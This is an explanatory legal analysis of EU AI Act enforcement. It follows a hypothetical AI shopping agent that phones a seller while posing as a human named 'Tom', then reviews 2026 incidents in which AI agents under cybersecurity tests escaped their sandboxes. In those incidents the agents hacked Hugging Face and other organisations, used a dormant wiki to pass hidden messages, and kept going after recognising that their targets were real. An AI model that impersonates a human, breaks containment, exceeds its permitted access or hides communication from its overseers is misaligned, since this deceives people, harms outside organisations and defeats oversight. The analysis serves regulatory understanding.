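Suppose Ingrid Holm of Gothenburg advertises a piano online for €900. An AI shopping agent working for a private customer phones her and introduces itself as Tom. It asks about the piano's condition, bargains her down to €750 and promises collection on Saturday. She turns away another buyer, but nobody comes. She doesn't learn that Tom is software until she rings the number back and a recording explains that it belongs to a shopping agent and names the company that sells the agent.

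The company, not its customer, has probably breached Article 50(1), because the agent did not identify itself as AI at the start of the call.

### Which authority is competent

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, rewrote Article 75(1), which divides AI systems between the AI Office and the national authorities.

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules if the company that sells the agent also developed the model, or if two companies in the same corporate group developed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the Commission had proposed to cover only cases where a single provider developed both, and that the group rule matches the position of the Council, which represents the member states. Without the group rule, a model maker could have avoided enforcement by the AI Office by selling its agent through a subsidiary.

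National authorities still supervise some of these systems, but a shopping agent is not among them. They supervise systems related to products under the Annex I safety laws, systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by banks, police forces and border authorities.

If a start-up built the agent on another company's model, Ingrid's complaint should go to the Swedish market surveillance authority. These authorities are responsible for their own country's territory, so this applies even if the start-up is based in Porto. A country can have more than one such authority. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that a separate body may check the high-risk systems of financial institutions or law enforcement.

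The start-up might come under the AI Office's supervision if it trained the model further, enough to become the provider of the modified model. It would then have developed both the system and the model, which seems to fit the wording of Article 75(1), although the Omnibus does not mention this case.

The agent might instead be a feature of the marketplace where Ingrid advertised her piano. If the Commission has designated that marketplace as a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act, the AI Office has authority over the agent no matter who made the model. Designation requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists Facebook, YouTube, Amazon's store, LinkedIn and TikTok among the designated services. This authority covers only systems that are the platform itself or are "integrated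 into" it. The Omnibus does not define integration, but an agent that people merely download from a large app store probably does not qualify.

| Who made the agent | Authority for the missing disclosure | Where Ingrid complains |
|---|---|---|
| The model's maker, or a company in the same group | AI Office | The Commission's online complaints tool |
| A start-up using another company's model | Swedish market surveillance authority | That authority, under its own procedure |
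| Any company, if the agent is integrated into a very large online platform | AI Office | The Commission's online complaints tool |

The AI Office has exclusive competence over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. This does not matter for the phone call, because Article 50(1) binds only providers, but it will matter for high-risk agents. If an employer uses a hiring agent from a company that also makes the agent's model, the AI Office will supervise that company and a national authority will supervise the employer. Both may need the same logs to find out why the agent rejected someone.

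Under Recital 32 of the Omnibus, the first check on an AI system in a very large platform is the risk assessment and audit already required by the Digital Services Act. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. But officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

### How Ingrid complains

Article 85 allows any natural or legal person with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act to complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, complainants need not show a specific interest. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, mentions consumers, companies and public interest organisations among those who can use the AI Office's tool. A Swedish consumer association could therefore complain about the calls even if the agent had never phoned it.

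The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is an online form in all official EU languages. Ingrid must identify herself, name the country where the incident happened and describe the alleged infringement in detail, and she can attach documents. The most useful evidence would be the phone number, the time of the call, a note of what "Tom" said, and the recorded message that revealed the company's name.

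She does not need to work out who made the model before she complains. If her complaint is outside the AI Office's remit, the Office will tell her and, with her consent, may refer it to the right national authority. She should give that consent in advance, since otherwise she may have to start again. People complaining about a bank should be particularly careful, because PPC Land found that the tool's list of exceptions is shorter than the Act's and leaves out financial institutions.

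Ingrid might also write to the Swedish authority about an agent that the AI Office supervises. The authority can then ask the Office to assess the case. The Omnibus contains two versions of this request. Under Article 75(2a), the authority must have "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement, name the company and the provisions concerned, and send the request through its country's single point of contact. The AI Office must then say within four months whether it will act, and give its reasons if it won't. Under Article 75a(2), the authority needs only a "reason to suspect" an infringement, but the AI Office has no deadline.

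Ingrid has no right to an answer within four months. Article 85 only requires authorities to take complaints into account in their market surveillance and handle them under their own procedures. The authority could file her complaint and wait until it had twenty similar ones before acting.

### What the Swedish authority can demand and order

For the start-up's agent, the Swedish authority has the powers of the EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. It can:

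- demand documents, technical specifications and data from the start-up;
- inspect business premises without notice;
- obtain the product under a false identity and test it;
- order the start-up to end the infringement;
- restrict the agent or have it withdrawn if the start-up does not comply.

The undercover test suits this complaint. An official could subscribe to the agent as an ordinary customer, ask it to enquire about a second-hand piano, and give it the number of a phone in the authority's office. A few dozen calls would show whether the agent regularly fails to disclose that it is AI or whether Ingrid's call was an exception. The authority could also ask the start-up for the agent's standing instructions and the software that places the calls, to see whether it had built in a disclosure.

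For high-risk systems, authorities can also demand access to the training data and, if other ways of checking compliance are not enough, to the source code. These powers do not apply to a shopping agent.

Before ordering a measure, the authority normally has to give the start-up at least ten working days to respond. A suitable order here would require the start-up to add a fixed spoken sentence to the start of every call by a set date. An order to withdraw the agent would be hard to justify for a first infringement that the start-up can correct in an afternoon.

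The start-up remains responsible even if it argues that the model ignored its instruction to disclose, because Article 50(1) places the duty on the provider of the system. The Swedish authority cannot investigate the model's maker, since only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It can ask the Commission to use its powers over the model where this is necessary and proportionate. Article 75(3) provides a faster route, in which the AI Office supplies information about a model within 30 days, but only for investigations of high-risk systems.

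### What the AI Office can do about the agent

If the agent comes from the model's maker or is part of a very large platform, the AI Office has the same powers as a national authority, and the Omnibus describes several of them in more detail. The Office can use them as soon as it receives a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation.

The Office can request information by "simple request" or by formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request, although it risks a fine if it replies with false information. It has to reply to a formal decision. The Office can also order a company to keep its data, which would stop the provider from deleting the records of its agent's calls while officials decide whether to investigate.

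During an inspection, officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can ask national authorities to inspect for them, and can ask local police for help if a company obstructs the visit. A provider with all its staff in California has no premises in the EU to inspect, so the Office would rely on information requests and its own tests of the agent.

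Many cases will probably end without a fine. Under Article 75b, the company can offer commitments, such as opening every call with a disclosure and checking each month that this happens. If the Office accepts the commitments, they become binding and the case closes. The Office can reopen the case if the company breaks the commitments or gave misleading information.

If there is no such agreement, the Office sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company can see the file and defend itself. The Office may then find that the company broke the rules, order it to comply and fine it. The Office publishes the decision and names the company. It can also charge the company for the cost of its work on the case. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can review the decision.

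The Office can enforce an order with periodic penalty payments. The Omnibus caps them at 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" for each day, which PPC Land reads as 5% of average daily turnover. On that reading, a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, or about €110 million a day, could pay up to €5.5 million for each day of delay.

### What the AI Office can do about the model

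The AI Office has separate powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. The powers increase in severity:

| Provision | What the Commission can do | Possible use after complaints about undisclosed calls |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | Ask what the maker told builders about the model's limitations |
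| Article 92 | Evaluate the model, with access through an API or other means, including source code | Test whether the model deceives people when it acts as an agent |
| Article 93 | Require the provider to comply or reduce risks; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Require better documentation or safeguards |
| Article 101 | Fine the provider | Punish an intentional or negligent breach |

The Commission can evaluate a model only if the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. One call about a piano would not justify an evaluation, but if agents from different companies, all running on the same model, lied about being human in thousands of calls, that might point to the systemic risk of harmful manipulation.

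The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requires measures, and the provider can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. The strongest measure, a recall, would work for a model that the provider serves through an API and can switch off for all customers in the EU, but not for one that companies have already downloaded.

The Commission published draft procedural rules for investigating and fining model providers on 12 March 2026, according to PPC Land.

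### A channel for the start-up and one for insiders

Ingrid cannot use the complaints tool to report a breach of the model rules in Articles 53 to 55. The start-up can report one through a separate channel under Article 89(2), described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

Suppose the start-up asked the model's maker whether the model tends to drop disclosures in long phone calls, and got no answer. Article 53 arguably entitles it to one, so it may have grounds to complain. To do so, it must fill in a template, explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, give reasons for the complaint, and email the signed form to the AI Office. Complaining would not excuse the start-up's own breach of Article 50(1), but it could lead the Office to request the missing information from the maker.

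Few start-ups may want to file a complaint. The form is not anonymous, and PPC Land notes that the company under investigation can access the file when defending itself. The Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the case. A start-up that depends on one model would be accusing its most important supplier, which could decline to renew the contract.

Someone inside the company can report a breach anonymously through the whistleblower tool that the Commission opened at the end of November 2025, as Pingen reports in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or of certain AI systems, including employees, contractors, shareholders and board members. They can answer the AI Office's questions through a secure inbox. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive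 has also protected them against retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act, according to the Commission's statement in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*.

An engineer might know that the company removed the opening disclosure because sellers hung up when they heard it. An undercover call could not establish that reason, which would show that the infringement was intentional rather than a technical fault. The reporting tool covers only providers within the AI Office's remit, so an engineer at the start-up would have to report to a national body instead.

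### How high the fines can be

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* gives the amended Article 99, which sets maximum fines for companies that provide or use AI systems. Each maximum is either a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The higher of the two applies to large companies, and the lower applies to small and medium-sized companies, which have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets.

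The fine for a missing disclosure is capped at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a start-up. For the same phone call, a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

The Omnibus extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps" (slightly larger companies with fewer than 750 employees), except for breaches of the bans in Article 5. The table also includes a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million.

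| Infringement | Limits | Large company, €40 billion | Small mid-cap, €100 million | Start-up, €2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans in Article 5 | €35 million or 7% | €2.8 billion | €35 million | €140,000 |
| Article 50 and most other duties | €15 million or 3% | €1.2 billion | €3 million | €60,000 |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €400 million | €1 million | €20,000 |
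| Duties of model providers (Article 101) | €15 million or 3% | €1.2 billion | €15 million | €15 million |

The last row differs because Article 101, as published on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, always applies the higher limit and has no exception for small companies. A start-up that became a model provider through further training could in theory face a fine of more than seven times its turnover. Such a fine is very unlikely because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate, but the difference gives small companies another reason to calculate their training compute carefully.

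These figures are maximums. When setting the actual fine, authorities consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional, what the company gained and how well it cooperated. If the disclosure failed in a few calls because of a software fault that the company reported and fixed, a warning may be enough. Most of the factors would count against a company that had its agent pose as "Tom" in a million calls because this got better prices.

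Member states set the detailed rules on national penalties, and in some countries courts impose the fines. The AI Office can apply the limit of €15 million or 3% to a breach of any applicable provision, including duties not listed in Article 99(4), such as AI literacy. When companies under national supervision breach those unlisted duties, each member state sets its own penalties.

### Whether the authorities are ready

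Member states had to notify the Commission of their single points of contact by 2 August 2025. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), citing a briefing from the European Parliament's think tank, reports that only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026. Other countries may have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission of a contact point. But without a contact point, a national authority cannot make the formal request that obliges the AI Office to answer within four months.

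The AI Office is small relative to the companies it supervises. In July 2026, the unit within the Office about to receive the new powers over models had 36 people, according to Stan in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). EU lawmakers evidently saw a risk of understaffing too, since Recital 29 of the Omnibus calls on the Commission to provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

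In July, OpenAI models being tested broke into another company's systems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a corporate blog post", Gao reports, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives a more positive picture. The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the rules on 2 August, with support from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. The reporting tools are running, and more than 180 organisations have signed the code on marking AI-generated content. The Commission adds that effective enforcement will also depend on member states properly designating their authorities and giving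 them enough resources.

Having one office in Brussels handle all complaints about an agent used across Europe is an improvement, because that office can recognise a pattern that 27 authorities, with a few complaints each, might miss. The number of signatories to the code has little bearing on Ingrid's case, because the code does not cover the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

The shortage of staff matters more for some rules than for others. Two officials with a phone can check whether an agent discloses that it is AI, so even a small authority could enforce Article 50(1). Evaluating a frontier model for loss of control takes specialists, computing power and months of work, and 36 people is a small staff for that. The high-risk rules will add much more work for national authorities from December 2027, when they will have to examine risk management files and bias tests.

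The criticism is therefore strongest for models and for countries that have not yet set up a working authority. In such a country, there could be no authority to handle a complaint about the start-up's agent, since the AI Office has no jurisdiction over it and could only refer the complaint back. An identical call from a large model maker's agent would fall under the AI Office, which is already working. Large companies may reach more people, but small ones can cheaply build many agents on other companies' models.

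This rule is also hard to enforce through complaints, however many staff an authority has, because people who never find out that they spoke to an AI system have no reason to complain. Ingrid found out only because she rang back. Authorities that rely on complaints will mostly hear about agents that are bad at passing for human. To find the others, they would have to test agents on their own initiative, which the law already allows.

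### What Ingrid can get

If Ingrid's complaint succeeds, the company has to change its agent and may have to pay a fine, but she receives none of the money. Fines imposed by the AI Office go into the EU budget, and the Act gives her no right to compensation. The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not help her either, because it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems.

Complainants have stronger rights under data protection law. The GDPR lets them go to court if an authority does not deal with their complaint or does not inform them of its progress within three months, and they can claim compensation from a company that harmed them by breaking the rules. Steptoe also describes the AI Act's rights as limited compared with the GDPR's. If the agent recorded Ingrid's voice without a legal basis, a complaint to the Swedish data protection authority might achieve more than one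 under the AI Act.

Article 85 leaves other remedies open. Ingrid's loss is the sale she gave up, so her most obvious claim is against the customer who sent the agent. Swedish contract law determines whether the agent's promise to buy the piano for €750 binds that customer. She would first have to identify the customer, which would have been easier if the agent had named them. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, would not help her because they compensate for injuries and damage to property or data, but not for a lost sale.

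A consumer organisation may be able to do more if the agent has misled many people. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws that such organisations can enforce through representative actions, and the Omnibus made that article apply from 27 July 2026. A qualified organisation could ask a court to stop the undisclosed calls without waiting for an authority to act. It could also seek compensation for the people affected, but only where other EU or national law entitles them to it.

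## The 2026 incidents in which agents under test reached outside systems

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Unlike the shopping agent that phoned Ingrid, which was a product on sale, these agents were running in the companies' own tests. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. The Act mainly regulates what companies place on the market, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers these incidents.

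### What the companies disclosed

AI companies test how well their models can attack computer systems, partly to decide which safeguards the models need before release. For these tests they switch off some of the usual safeguards and try to keep the agents away from the internet.

In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running on one of them found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for each other, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. An internal team saw signs of this in late May. The managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was, and the tests resumed after repairs.

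From 10 July the agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, obtained some private data, and gained access to the company's messaging platform. They also used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day, and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

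In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". A week later it said the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. According to the August account, the prototype carried out the main intrusion, while agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated part of it and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Which model did what matters for the legal dispute because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale.

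Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, they did. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, one of which belonged to a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

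Anthropic began the review on 23 July, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had noticed nothing.

Google followed on 18 September, saying that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test after mistaking them for part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

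Outside researchers uncovered two more OpenAI incidents. In one, agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to each other. The other involved RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that the registry accepted no new sign-ups for four days from 12 May and had to delete over 500 malicious files. OpenAI said its agents had used the site only to get internet access for harmless tasks and to gather public information.

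| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Yes |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | May | September | None as of 18 September, according to the Commission |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Spring | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Press reports conflict |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic's account does not mention one |
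| Google, three companies | Before 18 September | 18 September | Soares does not mention one |

### How the Commission responded

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Soares cites an Agence Europe report that there were more than 30 recipients, which looks like a general check on the industry rather than an investigation of two companies.

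In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down so that safety research could catch up. A Commission spokesperson, asked about this, said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

The Commission's Henna Virkkunen described the requests in two speeches in October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that on 9 October she told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered three subjects:

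- security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of;
- external evaluation, meaning tests by independent outsiders;
- monitoring of how people use the models after release.

On 14 October she repeated the three subjects in Dublin, without naming any company. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Euronews, both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, and the Office sent its requests because it found those documents insufficient.

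The most recent news is a Bloomberg report of 4 December, summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open in December or January. They also said that the Commission had asked both companies in October for more detail on the breaches, including whether any EU-based organisations were affected. These questions may have followed up on the August requests, but the published accounts do not make this clear.

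The Commission has confirmed much less. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. This does not confirm that the questions concerned the summer's incidents or that formal proceedings are close. Neither Euronews nor Bloomberg names Google as a target.

### The case for excluding the tests

Lawyers who doubt that the Act applies rely mainly on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity. OpenAI never supplied its research prototype in this way.

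The definition of a GPAI model in Article 3(63) supports the same conclusion because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. If the prototype is not legally a GPAI model, it does not make OpenAI a GPAI model provider, and OpenAI has no Article 55 duties for it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built on concepts such as "placing on the market". He added that experts disagree on how the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release.

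Article 2(6) separately excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. This gives OpenAI a weaker basis for exemption, because it would have to show that the prototype served science alone. That would be difficult if the results also helped it build commercial models. OpenAI writes that it runs such evaluations partly to determine the right safeguards for deployment, which is product development. Recital 25 deals with product-oriented research separately, in terms that match Article 2(8).

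The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which Article 3(57) defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. An example would be a hospital trying out a diagnostic system on patients before the system goes on sale. The definition fits the OpenAI and Anthropic tests poorly because the companies meant them to stay inside closed environments, even though Hugging Face is a real company with real servers.

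One could reply that Article 2(8) only makes sense if tests stay contained, and that a company should not benefit from the exclusion when its containment fails. This is a sensible argument about the rule's purpose, but the wording of Article 3(57) gives it little support. It would be stronger against a company that knew its test environment was connected to the internet and kept testing anyway. The late-May observations at OpenAI could matter here, depending on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

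Even if the exclusion applies, Article 2(8) requires companies to comply with other EU law during their tests. Data protection law, for instance, may apply to personal data that an agent copied.

### The case for applying the Act

The Commission told Soares's publication, Tech Policy Press, that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model". As in its 2025 guidelines, the Commission considers that lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, months before the model goes on sale.

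Several parts of the Act support the view that the duty to address systemic risks applies before a model is released. Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. Lawmakers would have had little reason to list development separately if the duty began only at release. The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can also arise before training has finished.

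The recitals go further, with Recital 114 calling for measures throughout the model's lifecycle and for evaluations, particularly before the model first goes on the market. Under Recital 115, a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", which describes the Hugging Face intrusion quite well.

Recital 97 contains support for both sides. It says that the duties for models should apply once a model is on the market and repeats the exception for research and prototyping, but it also says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Recitals can help to interpret an article but cannot remove an exclusion in it, so the word "always" does not override the exclusion in Article 2(8).

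The Code of Practice adds another argument against OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed it. The law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the commitment on serious incidents applies across the entire model lifecycle, not only at deployment. A signatory that ignored an incident during training would struggle to claim that it was following the Code. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to models that Article 2 excludes.

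The two sets of provisions can be reconciled if the duties, once triggered, also cover the model's earlier development. On this reading, Article 2(8) exempts a model while its provider is still developing it. After placing the model on the EU market, however, the provider must be able to show that it assessed and reduced the risks from the start of training. It could not dismiss an intrusion during testing on the ground that the model was not yet on the market. This gives effect to both the word "development" in Article 55 and the exclusion in Article 2(8).

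The Commission's statement suggests a broader reading, in which the duties already bind the provider during training. That works reasonably well for a model that a company has notified to the Commission and plans to sell in the EU. It is much harder to defend for a prototype that will never be sold, because it has no release date from which the duties could extend back and no clear link to the EU market.

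Supporters of the broad reading can point out that a model under test often has fewer safeguards than the version on sale, as the models in these incidents did. If the Act ignored such models, it would leave them out when they were most dangerous. But a rule with no connection to the market would make the AI Office responsible for experiments anywhere in the world. The Act's scope in Article 2(1) instead begins with providers that place models on the market in the Union.

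### When a related model is already on sale

The dispute over unreleased models does not settle the whole Hugging Face case, because the case also involved GPT-5.6 Sol. DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology companies, notes that this model has been released in Europe and that its provider has duties under the Act. Article 2(8) is worded to exclude only tests done before a model is placed on the market. Later tests of the same model are not excluded, even if they take place in a laboratory.

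OpenAI could argue that it tested a different version, because it had reduced the model's tendency to refuse cyberattacks. This argument looks weak because the Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later changes to a model as part of its lifecycle. A better defence would be that GPT-5.6 Sol played a minor part and that the prototype would have entered Hugging Face without it.

The same guidelines could also bring the prototype under the Act. If OpenAI developed it from the same pre-training run as a model on sale, the Commission could treat the two as one model that is already on the market. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but does not say whether they share a pre-training run, so the AI Office would have good reason to ask.

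Anthropic's position depends on when each run took place and whether Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were then on sale in the EU, but its report does not say either. If Opus 4.7 was on sale there, the exclusion would not cover the four runs that did the most serious damage. If Anthropic released it in the EU only afterwards, the duties could still apply to those earlier runs. Anthropic might therefore be more exposed under the Act than OpenAI, even though the intrusion at Hugging Face was larger. The internal research model that stopped by itself raises the same question as OpenAI's prototype.

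### What the AI Office could order

The three readings lead to different powers over the same incident:

| Reading | Models covered | What the AI Office could do |
|---|---|---|
| The duties apply only from release | Models already on the EU market, such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Request information, evaluate the released model, require safeguards for it, restrict or recall it |
| The duties reach back after release | The same models, including their earlier training and testing | Also examine past tests, and object to a risk assessment that leaves out an incident |
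| The duties apply from the start of training | Also models that have not been released | Also require better containment during tests, or restrict a later release in the EU |

Under Article 93, the Office can require a company to take measures against systemic risk, such as building a safer test environment, only if its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about such a risk in the EU. A recall would achieve nothing against OpenAI's prototype, because it was never on the market and OpenAI has already deactivated and encrypted it.

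Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models, run its own evaluations, require safeguards and recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". He presents these powers as sufficient, but the lawyers disagree about the condition that models be placed on the EU market.

Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin sees a practical problem too, because a provider can say that it has fixed the fault or switched to another model. He suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has resolved the safety problems. In cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters similarly argues that patching a specific weakness is no longer enough, because a system may return to the same behaviour by another route. At OpenAI, agents regained internet access on the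 day the company finished rebuilding the affected system, so an order that named only the original fault would have done little good.

The Commission could impose a fine under any reading of the Act that covers at least one of the models. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption. This theory is consistent with reading the Act's duties as covering work done before a model goes on the market, as long as the Commission can connect the failure to a model on the EU market.

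The companies could also object to the timing of a fine. The Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026, after the known OpenAI and Anthropic intrusions, so a fine for earlier conduct could be challenged as retroactive. A fine would be easier to defend if the failure continued into August, for example if a company had still not corrected a risk assessment or filed a report.

### Whether the companies had to report

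The duty to report serious incidents raises the same question of which models it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* takes the narrow view that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and notes that OpenAI's prototype never was. But GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement could trigger the duty for the Hugging Face intrusion, because under the Code a model's role in an incident can be indirect.

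The harm must also be serious. The Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), does not mention hacking, but an intrusion can still qualify, for example if agents copy personal data in breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The Code explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which its signatories must report within five days.

OpenAI probably had to report the Hugging Face incident, because control of a server, stolen credentials and access to private data amount to a serious cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) also considers the incident reportable, but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI did notify the AI Office. If the five-day reporting period began when OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, it had until 25 July.

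It is less clear whether the Act required OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv and Soares both treat a report as required under the Act. The spokesperson's reported remarks do not settle that question, and Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

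Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is serious and irreversible. A four-day stop to new registrations is hardly irreversible, and a package registry may not be critical infrastructure. The researchers who revealed the incident say that OpenAI's agents also tried to exploit a security flaw, which OpenAI says it cannot confirm. If the researchers are right, the case for calling this a serious cybersecurity breach is stronger. If the agents only used the site to reach public information, OpenAI probably did not have to report the incident.

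The wiki incident is further from the threshold, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. It fits neither the Code's category for security breaches nor the one for serious harm, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes. OpenAI treated it as misalignment (models behaving in ways the company had not intended) rather than as a security incident.

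News outlets also disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote on 7 September that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed a report but would not say when it arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both outlets seem to rely on the same remarks by Regnier, who said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". The date matters because the law requires reports without undue delay, and according to Reuters, OpenAI's management knew about the wiki weeks before the company spoke publicly.

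If Anthropic had a duty to report, the database is the most likely reason. If its several hundred rows contained personal data, the incident may have breached EU data protection law, provided that law applied to the company concerned. The theft of a security company's credentials could also count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. In that case, the five-day reporting period would have ended on 29 July if it began when Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July, the day before it published its account.

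All these deadlines start only when a provider learns that its model was involved. In late July, Anthropic found an incident from April, and only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look. The Code requires signatories to keep track of relevant information, so a company that never checked its test records could breach that commitment even if it missed no reporting deadline. In mid-September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment faster. The framework may reveal more incidents like the one involving the wiki, but it does not change which incidents a company must report under the Act.
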